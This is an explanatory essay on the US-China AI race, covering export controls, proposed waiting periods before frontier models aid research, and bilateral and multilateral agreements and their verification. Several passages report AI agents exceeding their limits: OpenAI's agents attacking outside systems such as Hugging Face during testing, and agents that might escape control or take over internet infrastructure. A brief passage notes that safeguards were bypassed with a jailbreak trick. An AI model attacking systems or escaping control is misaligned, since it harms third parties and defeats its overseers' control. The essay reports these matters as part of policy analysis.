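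The domestic explanation works well for chips and adoption, where China is visibly pushing hard. It is less relevant to the fear of a race to superintelligence, because there is little sign of a national programme to explain. The danger Ó hÉigeartaigh warns of is mostly in the future. Rendall and colleagues also think China may come to feel compelled to race if the American story of a race becomes widely accepted.

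The self-fulfilling argument would have better evidence if China decided to pool computing power for AGI, or to abandon a safety rule, and officials justified the decision by pointing to the United States. The export controls and the push for domestic chips are weaker evidence, since Beijing had other reasons for both.

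## The case for a democratic lead and the replies to it

Many people who want the United States to stay ahead of China also worry about AI safety. They argue that an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI would be a catastrophe even if it kept full control of the technology, and that a country with a secure lead has time to be careful. If they are right, trying to beat China could reduce the pressure to cut corners, because that pressure is usually strongest when rivals are close.

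Leopold Aschenbrenner popularised this case in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a comfortable lead would let the United States spend extra time on safety at the most dangerous moment, while a lead of a few months would force it to rush. The fullest recent version is *2028*, which Anthropic published in May 2026.

### Dictatorship without enforcers

Dictators have always needed people to spy on, arrest and shoot their opponents, and those people sometimes refuse. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit on repression. It points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. A dictatorship that no longer depended on human enforcers might last indefinitely and, like human extinction, be impossible to reverse. Someone who expects this will set enmity towards the Chinese government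 close to 1.

There is also a military argument for a democratic lead. According to Anthropic, the Chinese army already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind would be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen.

Anthropic adds that Chinese developers are less careful. Only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In American government tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures concern misuse more than loss of control, and several Chinese companies have since published better safety reports. The figures are still some evidence that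 a Chinese victory would be more dangerous for everyone.

But the fear of automated repression also applies to countries other than China. In the same June essay, Amodei warns that a fully automated drone army could obey unlawful orders that American soldiers would refuse, and that AI companies could become powerful enough to capture the state. He proposes legal limits on both. A democratic lead therefore protects people from AI-enabled dictatorship only if the leading country stays democratic as its government and companies gain power.

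### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

In the first scenario, the United States tightens its chip controls and stops Chinese companies from copying American models. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. China doesn't match the 2028 American models until 2029 or 2030, which gives democracies time to set rules for AI.

In the second scenario, the US government leaves the gaps in its controls open or loosens them. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster in its economy and armed forces. Chinese hackers gain access to more infrastructure abroad, and cheap Chinese data centres and models spread through poorer countries.

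The scenarios differ on safety because a close race changes how companies and governments behave. Anthropic expects that in such a race companies would release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thinks safety talks with Chinese experts would go best if the United States were far ahead. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that this advantage has a limit, because Beijing will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place.

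The laboratories that share the frontier in the first scenario are all American, so they would still be racing each other.

### Slowing down while ahead

In two essays from autumn 2026, Amodei tries to combine an American lead with more caution. In the first, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons for slowing down. One is that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was increasingly helping to build its successors. The other is that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during testing, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models.

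Amodei proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Democratic governments and their companies would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Finally, the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. He thought "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time for alignment.

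In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and a requirement that safety keep up with capability. The speed limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model in research on the next one.

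Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) adds that the 14 days could grow over time.

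### What a wait costs

If a developer stops all its research during the wait while its rivals continue at full speed, its lead shrinks by a day for every day it waits. The 93-day lead in public models would fall to 33 days after a 60-day wait and to three days after a 90-day wait.

A real wait would slow research without stopping it, because the company could keep using its previous model. But the rule would apply to every new frontier model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the total effect using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37.

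The table shows what remains of leads of different lengths if China does not slow down at all.

| Lead at the start | After a full stop of 60 days | After a full stop of 90 days | After a total delay of 126 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 33 days | 3 days | China ahead by 33 days |
| 6 months | 123 days | 93 days | 57 days |
| 12 months | 305 days | 275 days | 239 days |
| 24 months | 670 days | 640 days | 604 days |

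Amodei thinks American companies are "rarely more than 6-12 months ahead of Chinese models" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). That figure is closer to an upper limit than an average. A lead of that length leaves room for the 60-day rule, but the three-month lead that public scores suggest does not, unless something also slows China.

Gould and Bostock point out that none of these waits gains the year or two that Amodei hopes for. If China kept its pace, an American slowdown that gained one or two years would use up the entire 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic wants the United States to build.

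A company that waits alone loses a larger share of its lead over American rivals than of its lead over China, since American companies are, according to Amodei, rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week wait would use up nearly half of a three-month lead. If a law imposed the same wait on every American developer, none would lose ground to another and only the lead over China would shrink.

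### If China learns from American models

Some Chinese progress comes from distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. The table nevertheless treats Chinese progress as independent of American progress.

If a rival does no research of its own and reproduces every American advance 93 days later, a 90-day American pause would shrink the gap to three days' worth of progress. The rival would then run out of advances to copy and have to wait for new American results, so the lead would return to its original length 93 days after the Americans resumed.

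A leader therefore loses no lasting advantage by slowing down against a rival that only copies, and gains none by racing, since faster progress also gives the rival more to copy. Chinese laboratories are somewhere between this case and the one in the table. They have excellent researchers of their own, so a laboratory that caught up by copying might take the lead while the Americans were still waiting.

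The effect of a waiting rule would depend partly on whether companies could sell a new model during the wait. If they could, a customer in China might use the model for the research that its maker had to postpone. Parekh (2026) writes in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models, but only until its filters against misuse improve.

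Theft is a more serious problem. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can remove it overnight by stealing a model's weights. American laboratories are not on track to defend themselves against a foreign state, so time spent on security may protect more of the lead than it gives up. Anthropic gave security as one of its main reasons for the six-week delay.

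### If chip controls slow China

Advocates of a lead rely heavily on export controls, which would let the United States slow down without China catching up. There is good evidence that the controls limit China's supply of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, a leading Chinese chip maker, at only 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at top Chinese laboratories call the chip shortage a main obstacle and blame the controls for it.

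The effect of the export controls on models is harder to establish, because Chinese models have stayed within months of the American frontier. Anthropic attributes this to distillation and to gaps in the controls. American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres, which was possible because the law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use.

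A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this second gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

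If each release were as big a step as before, Moonshot would progress at half its present speed. If American developers then stopped for 90 days, their lead would shrink by 45 days instead of 90. They could spend half their time waiting without their lead shrinking.

If they did not wait, their lead would grow by half a month every month. Starting from three months in December 2026, it would reach 12 months in mid-2028, in time for Anthropic's first scenario, but would not reach 24 months until mid-2030. Waiting would use up some of the lead, so every month of it would push these dates back.

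This case assumes conditions that favour the controls. Washington may grant licences, smugglers may find new routes, and Moonshot may make each of its less frequent releases a bigger advance. The controls may also increase Chinese hostility, which makes a country that is behind more willing to take risks. If China develops enough chips of its own, the controls will eventually lose most of their effect. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to happen soon, though it competes with Chinese laboratories and would benefit from tighter controls.

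### The cost of safety rules

Opponents of regulation argue that safety rules would waste the American lead. Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) tries to quantify the loss. The main American safety bills at the time required the largest companies to publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help cause mass casualties. Alexander estimated that the tests might cost $25 million for a model that cost at least $25 billion to train, or about a thousandth of the total.

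People at AI labs told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would bring the full cost closer to 1%. Alexander allowed another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If the United States has ten times as much computing power as China, a 2% rise in training costs would reduce its effective advantage to about 9.8 times.

Alexander also estimates that a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of one to two years. If every tenfold increase adds the same amount of time, changes of other sizes can be converted into time as well. The table applies this rule to several cases.

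| Change | American advantage in computing power | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules add 2% to training costs | from 10 to 9.8 times | 3–6 days |
| Ten rules each add 10% of the original cost | from 10 to 5 times | 4–7 months |
| The government allows large chip sales to China | from 10 to 2 times | 8–17 months |

The last row uses projections by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, for the chips each country would add in 2026. Alexander finds it odd that David Sacks opposed safety rules in the name of the race but tried to dismantle export controls, since by this reckoning the chip sales would shrink the lead over 80 times as much as the rules would.

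The estimate depends on what the rules require. A mandatory delay adds little expense but takes a lot of time. On Alexander's scale, a 60-day delay equals a 21–46% rise in training costs, which would reduce the tenfold advantage to between 6.8 and 8.3 times. The 1–2% figure therefore fits the disclosure and testing bills of 2025 but not Amodei's waiting period, which nobody had proposed at the time.

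The tenfold advantage is also a national figure, and no American company has all of it. Parrack puts the national advantage at about nine to one, but a leading American laboratory's advantage over its Chinese counterpart at only about 3.5 to one. By Alexander's conversion, the smaller advantage is worth a lead of six to 13 months, close to Amodei's 6–12 months. A 2% cost would still shorten that lead by only three to six days, because the conversion depends on the percentage change.

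A bigger doubt is whether more computing power produces a lasting lead. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much computing power makes research about 1.9 times as fast, so the lead should grow by nearly six months a year. But Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days with Kimi K3 to 64 with K3.1 Pro. Two releases are weak evidence, but they fit the view that Chinese laboratories make up for having fewer chips by learning from American work.

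Parrack sees the American advantage in computing power as a reason not to worry much about losing a few months. Suppose the United States has nine units of computing power and China has one. If China puts half a unit into research and the United States matches it, the Americans have 8.5 units left for running AI and China has 0.5. The Americans could then run 17 times as many AI workers and cyber defenders, even if their models were no better. This helps only if greater numbers can make up for losing a lead in quality, which is doubtful if the first superintelligence is decisive.

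A slower pace may also prevent accidents that delay development. According to Parrack, failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release set OpenAI back by weeks to months in 2026, and the company had to notify more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents. Alexander adds that safety laws requiring companies to protect their model weights also guard against Chinese spies. Either effect could easily outweigh a loss of three to six days.

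### Would a lead be decisive?

Critics of racing, such as Arbel and Tokson, think quick copying leaves the contest without a finish line. Anthropic also says the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line, but still believes a long lead would let democracies shape how the world uses AI. Quick copying makes such a lead harder to build, but also makes briefly losing it less harmful.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But Bauschard thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and asks how slightly better models would lead to military domination. Winning a war also depends on factories, energy, minerals, logistics and allies. If nuclear deterrents could survive even superintelligence, a possibility Rendall and colleagues discuss, the country behind in AI could still deter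 an attack.

Amodei's comparison of marines and swordsmen assumes a three-year lead, far longer than either country has now. The strongest reply is that AI might soon develop much faster. If AI systems made research 12 times as fast, a three-month lead would equal three years of progress at today's pace. A 60-day wait would then give up two years of that progress, just when safety researchers most needed to catch up.

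Whether a short lead is decisive therefore depends largely on whether AI development speeds up this much. Amodei's speed limit is meant to prevent this. Short leads would matter less if the limit worked in both countries, but if it worked only in the United States, a Chinese laboratory could accelerate first.

### The risk of winning with an unsafe system

In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing would not serve even a purely self-interested country. They think it would make catastrophes more likely by leaving too little time for safety research and by making nuclear powers afraid of sudden defeat. They also doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. They see international cooperation, perhaps backed by deterrence, as a safer way to get most of the benefits.

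Their argument does not require a Chinese victory to be harmless. It requires the extra risk of a catastrophe to outweigh the better chance of winning. Using the enmity scale, e, the value of a policy to an American government is

(1 − risk of catastrophe) × (1 − e × chance that China wins),

where the second chance assumes that no catastrophe happens. The table compares racing with a more careful policy in four invented cases and gives the enmity above which racing is better.

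| Risk of catastrophe, racing / careful | Chance of an American win, racing / careful | Racing is better if enmity is above |
|---|---|---|
| 20% / 10% | 90% / 60% | 0.36 |
| 20% / 10% | 90% / 80% | 1 |
| 50% / 25% | 90% / 60% | 1 |
| 2% / 1% | 90% / 60% | 0.03 |

If misalignment is very unlikely, as in the last row, almost any dislike of a Chinese victory is enough to justify racing. If misalignment is likely, or if the careful policy gives up only a little of the lead, even someone who thinks a Chinese victory is nearly as bad as extinction should prefer the careful policy. Two people with the same view of the Chinese government can therefore disagree about racing because they differ on how likely misalignment is or how much of the lead the careful policy gives up.

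The incidents of 2026 make it harder to defend a very low estimate of the risk. Amodei wrote in September that within 6 to 12 months, agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable might be able to take over much of the internet's machinery. He still believes that careful companies can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and considers even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate. Bauschard asks why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make every other source of national strength irrelevant.

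A similar dispute concerns whether a careful company should take part at all. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post defends Anthropic by supposing that AI has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic builds it and 60% if someone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of being first, its participation raises the overall odds from 60% to about 67%. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's racing makes others race too. If that lowered everyone's odds by more than seven percentage points, Anthropic would do more good by staying out.

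### Whether anyone would spend the lead on safety

A lead makes AI safer only if the leading country slows down at some point. Anthropic has begun to slow down. Besides the delay and the 14-day wait, it is moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior capabilities researchers, into safety and security work, according to Parekh.

Critics think these steps are too small or too hard to check. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days grossly inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that self-improving AI needs six more generations of Claude models to become extremely powerful, in which case the waits would total 84 days. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether the company might have just finished pretraining a group of models and needed the computing power for later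 training stages anyway. If so, the company would give up little by delaying.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that companies competing for customers and investors should be allowed to regulate themselves, and notes that Anthropic was ahead when it called for a slowdown. A company in the lead might favor a rule that froze everyone's position. But Amodei's proposed law would bind Anthropic too, and let the government or licensed outside testers block its models.

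The American government has so far treated its lead mainly as something to protect, as Trump did when he rejected a slowdown in September. If that attitude persists, a longer lead would not make the government more cautious, because a president who refuses to slow down when three months ahead could also refuse when 12 months ahead.

Companies also cannot easily use a national lead for extra testing on their own. If the United States were a year ahead of China but Anthropic were only a month ahead of OpenAI, Anthropic could do a month of extra testing before it lost first place. The rest of the year would be available only if American companies slowed down together, and Amodei acknowledges that some ways of coordinating would face legal obstacles without government support.

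Mowshowitz reports that Amodei tells people who worry about China that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei therefore supports both tighter chip controls and a binding American speed limit. Chip controls alone might produce the longer lead in Anthropic's first scenario, but without the speed limit American companies would have little reason to use that lead for safety.

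## Agreements between two governments and among many

The way people describe AI competition also affects whom they expect to sign an agreement. People who see a contest between the United States and China expect those two governments to sign, while people who see many competitors want companies and other governments to sign too. An agreement between two governments is easier to negotiate and check than one among many parties, but it doesn't bind anyone else.

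### Two members or ten

If every member of an agreement monitors every other, an agreement between two governments involves one pair, while an agreement among ten involves 45. Full compliance also becomes less likely as membership grows. If each member independently has a 95% chance of complying, the chance that all comply is about 90% with two members and about 60% with ten. Each of the ten would need about a 99% chance of complying to match the two-member agreement.

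False alarms also become more likely as an agreement adds members. Suppose that a year of monitoring an honest member has a 2% chance of wrongly finding a breach. Two members that monitor each other then face a 4% chance of at least one false alarm a year, while ten members that each monitor the other nine face an 84% chance. If one shared inspectorate monitors the ten instead, the chance falls to 18%, because each member is monitored once rather than nine times.

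All these figures are illustrative, and they assume that outcomes for different members are independent. Real members react to each other, so one visible breach can make the rest abandon the agreement. Good inspections can also keep all of them honest at once. The figures also treat every member as equally important. If eight of the ten have no frontier developer, their breaches would do little direct harm, and the agreement would depend mainly on the other two.

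A two-country deal is weak because everyone else can carry on. If the United States and China stopped developing stronger models for a year, an outsider three months behind that continued at a quarter of their former speed would catch up just as the year ended. An outsider could well start that close, because the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro have been public since 4 November and no later agreement can recall the copies. The outsider would still need many advanced chips, so a short pause by two countries could work without anyone else, but a long one would need more members or tight control of chips.

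Each government also has to get its own companies to comply. An American president who promised China a slower pace of AI development would need the companies' consent, a new law, or more of the case-by-case restrictions that VandeHei described.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in September

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but the talks lapsed. After Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that he and Xi had agreed to new talks. A Chinese spokesman called the two countries the "two leading AI powers". At first only China announced the talks. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted that the United States had issued no similar statement.

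People can support talks without trusting Beijing. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported that former officials believe safety talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That argument could persuade people who mainly want to beat China, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say little, since they can expect their US counterparts to be collecting information.

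On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng to prepare for Xi's visit to Washington. According to the Hong Kong outlet Now Finance, Bessent said they had agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue, which overlooks the Geneva meeting.

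At the summit, the two governments committed to hold a dialogue to "exchange views" on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements, which are almost identical. The White House wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, and expected the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council wrote "AI" and expected it "in November".

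The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use the new name, although the Chinese statement does not use it. The difference is trivial, but each government was evidently free to describe the result in its own words.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what the two governments would tell each other. By mid-November, public statements had still not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither government promised to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

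During the visit, Xi asked for safeguards while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but said analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

The channel could still prevent a serious mistake. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing in 2026. If American AI agents attacked a Chinese electricity company in the same way, Beijing might mistake this for a deliberate act by the American government. By calling promptly, American officials could explain what had happened and help the Chinese company stop the attack.

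But a government that reports such an incident admits that it lost control of an AI system and reveals something about what the system can do. Without an agreed threshold for reporting, officials may call too late or not at all. And if the agents spread through servers in Ireland or Singapore, the governments there would not be connected to the line.

### What happened in Shenzhen

The next meeting took place on 19 November in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue, and he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release.

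The day after the meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. Xiong (2026), in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, reports that Xi wanted both countries to keep AI under human control and guard against its security risks, but does not mention a military agreement.

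Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. A commander who approves a hundred AI-chosen targets in a minute is "involved", but can hardly have judged each one. Biden and Xi's narrower statement in November 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, is easier to interpret because a nuclear launch is a single, rare decision.

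It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. In September Bessent said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen in about two months to discuss AI risks and the channel. The two presidents did discuss AI there, and both governments may count that as the dialogue. But neither the American nor the Chinese account mentions a meeting of officials, a procedure for the channel or a definition of an incident. Trump and Xi will have another opportunity to discuss AI in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

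Nothing the two governments have announced so far requires either to give up any of its position in AI. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he called an American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department took steps to further restrict Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented in data centres abroad. A government can hold talks of this kind and still describe AI as a race it must win. It would find it harder to agree to limit the speed of AI development, because that might reduce its lead.

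### Companies, coalitions and the United Nations

Trump and six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Its members are companies, namely Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Reuters reported on 3 December that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and Amazon, which makes the best American open-weight model, has not signed.

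France organised the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Google and Meta had signed the White House Accord six weeks earlier, so they do not object to every voluntary promise.

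Two broader plans are still proposals. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. A week earlier, as Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight.

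| Arrangement | Members | Duties | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Exchange views, warn each other of incidents | None announced |
| White House Accord | Six American companies | Internal safety teams, outside audits | No penalties |
| Paris Call | Six countries, ten companies | Outside testing "where appropriate", shared alerts | No deadlines or common limits |
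| Manchester Compact (proposed) | To be negotiated, starting from the G20 | Oversight, disclosure, independent checks, beneficial use | Still open |
| UN framework (proposed) | Potentially all countries | Manage AI risks | Independent oversight, still to be designed |

Each of the first three includes either the two leading governments or several leading companies, but not both. The two proposals could bring in many more countries, but the American government opposes that kind of arrangement in principle. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026) adds in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American government has asked the G20 not to govern AI.

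Trump repeated the objection in Shenzhen, opposing global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block the Manchester Compact or insist on weak wording. A government that thinks only China matters loses less by blocking or weakening the compact, since it can talk to Beijing directly.

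### Why the Accord may not slow anyone down

Gan applies the model of racing laboratories to the White House Accord and predicts that the Accord will not slow them. Audits don't change the prize or the number of rivals, so each laboratory still gains as much by arriving sooner. The Accord also lets each company decide how much computing power it devotes to more capable models.

Audits could still make AI safer if they led companies to do more safety research. Gan tests an extreme version, far beyond what the Accord requires, in which every laboratory has to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. In Gan's formula, extra computing power brings diminishing returns, so researchers would learn only about 1.6 times as fast. The probability of catastrophe in a three-laboratory race falls from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule on speed.

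Gan's prediction leaves out some ways audits might slow a company. An auditor might find a fault that embarrasses the company into delaying a release, or insurers and large customers might start to demand a good report. Outside auditors would also be useful for checking compliance if Congress ever passed a speed limit. But each of these requires a further step that the Accord does not include.

### Washington and Beijing first

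Some people who want a global agreement might still start with one between the United States and China. Those two countries have so much of the computing power and talent that limits agreed between them would cover most of the work that could produce a dangerous system. They could then offer other countries access to models and chips in return for joining, and refuse chips to those that stayed out. Getting nearly 200 governments to agree could take years, and the United States and China would keep racing in the meantime.

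The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union were bitter enemies, but both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, and in 1967 they presented identical drafts of the treaty to a disarmament conference. Almost every country eventually joined.

The same treaty also supports the main objection. It recognises five nuclear powers and requires every other member to forgo nuclear weapons and accept inspections. India refused to sign because it considered this discriminatory, and tested a nuclear device in 1974. A similar AI agreement would let the United States and China keep the most capable systems and ask everyone else to stay behind. Other countries would probably resent this more than the nuclear version, because powerful AI is useful for medicine, business and science as well as for war.

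Salib expects China to refuse permanent second place. A country with no frontier developer has less to give up, and it might accept third place in return for safety and reliable access to good models. But it would be relying on two governments that could change the terms later.

Leaving other countries out for too long can also weaken an agreement between the two main ones. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. China never joined the treaty, and it built many such missiles. When the United States left in 2019, it mainly blamed Russian violations, but American officials also complained that the limits did not apply to China. If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow AI development and a third country did not, each would have a similar reason to leave the agreement.

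Whether to start with two governments or many therefore depends on the subject. Limits on training the most capable models could start with the two countries that have most of the chips, since the limits need both of them. Incident alerts work better with many members from the beginning, because an escaped agent or a stolen model can turn up anywhere and warnings are easy to share.

### What middle powers want

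Middle powers, which have no frontier developer, disagree about what they want from an agreement. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that such countries should act together, because those not at the table are "on the menu". He wanted Canada to work with other democracies on AI so it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant technology companies. Burnham's plan and the Paris Call fit that approach, since both would let governments other than Washington and Beijing help write the rules.

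Many poorer countries are more concerned with getting AI at all. China formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026). Chinese models appeal to these countries partly because the weights are free to download. If the United States and China agreed to stop publishing the weights of powerful models, they might reduce misuse, but they would also take away models these countries can run without anyone's permission.

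The partnerships also show how the two-country framing can lead each side to treat other states as prizes. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times claimed that Washington had sought AI talks because it feared Beijing was getting ahead, especially after the deals in Shanghai. American officials who define victory as a world that runs on American technology similarly treat third countries' choices as a measure of who is winning. A government in Nairobi or Jakarta may care less about which side supplies its AI than about the price, the language it works in and whether the supplier can switch it off.

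Middle powers have some public support for a wider agreement. In the seven-country survey experiment described earlier, respondents outside China and the United States preferred international regulation.

The United States and China would need help from middle powers to verify even an agreement between just the two of them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries host data centres, including some where Chinese companies reportedly train their best models. A treaty that counted only the chips in the United States and China would miss the ones in these data centres.

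### What inspectors would have to check

Gan has a companion paper on verified restraint between countries, but the main model's formulas already give a rough idea of how good verification would have to be. In the earlier case of two American laboratories and one Chinese one, if all three agree to the common rule but the Chinese laboratory secretly breaks it, the risk of catastrophe rises from 6% to about 17%. That laboratory's chance of winning without a catastrophe rises from 31% to about 71%.

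On a scale where Gan values a laboratory's existing business at 1 and the prize at 3, keeping the deal is worth about 1.6 to the Chinese laboratory, cheating undetected about 2.7, and an open race among all three about 0.5. If discovery leads straight to an open race, the laboratory gains by cheating only if its chance of going undetected is above about 50%. An American laboratory would face the same temptation.

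Inspectors would therefore not need to be perfect, but the 50% figure is optimistic. It depends on inspectors discovering the breach before the cheater gains a useful head start. It is also based only on profit, and a government that expects a decisive strategic advantage would accept worse odds.

What inspectors need to see depends on what the members have promised.

| Promise | What inspectors would have to check | Main difficulty |
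|---|---|---|
| Limit on research speed | Where advanced chips are and how much of their time goes to research | The same chips also serve customers |
| Wait before a new model helps with research | When training ended and who has used the model since | Use inside a company leaves no public trace |
| Prompt incident reports | Records of tests and of what AI agents did | Companies and governments may hide embarrassing events |
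| Humans in military decisions | Who approves an attack, with what information and how much time | Armed forces keep their procedures secret |
| No dangerous open-weight models | Test results before release | Nobody can recall a model after release |

Chips are the easiest place to start when verifying an agreement. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a large data centre can use as much electricity as a city, so a government would struggle to hide one from satellites. Inspectors could compare each country's chip purchases with the data centres it declares, but they would also have to find out what the chips were being used for. Better training methods let developers achieve the same result with fewer chips, so any limit based on chips would need regular revision.

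Inspectors also need access to unreleased models, because public rankings do not show how long a company has had a model without releasing it. American developers are beginning to give outside evaluators such access, but Washington would be very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors into OpenAI's offices, where they could learn how to build the models or steal the weights. Beijing would be just as unlikely to let American inspectors into DeepSeek's offices, for the same reasons.

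Each country could instead use its own evaluators and share only their results. The other country could check the results for released models by testing those models itself, but it would have to trust the rest. A country caught reporting falsely about its released models would lose credibility on the others. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected from the dialogue would help, since two countries cannot compare their models' dangerous skills if they measure them differently.
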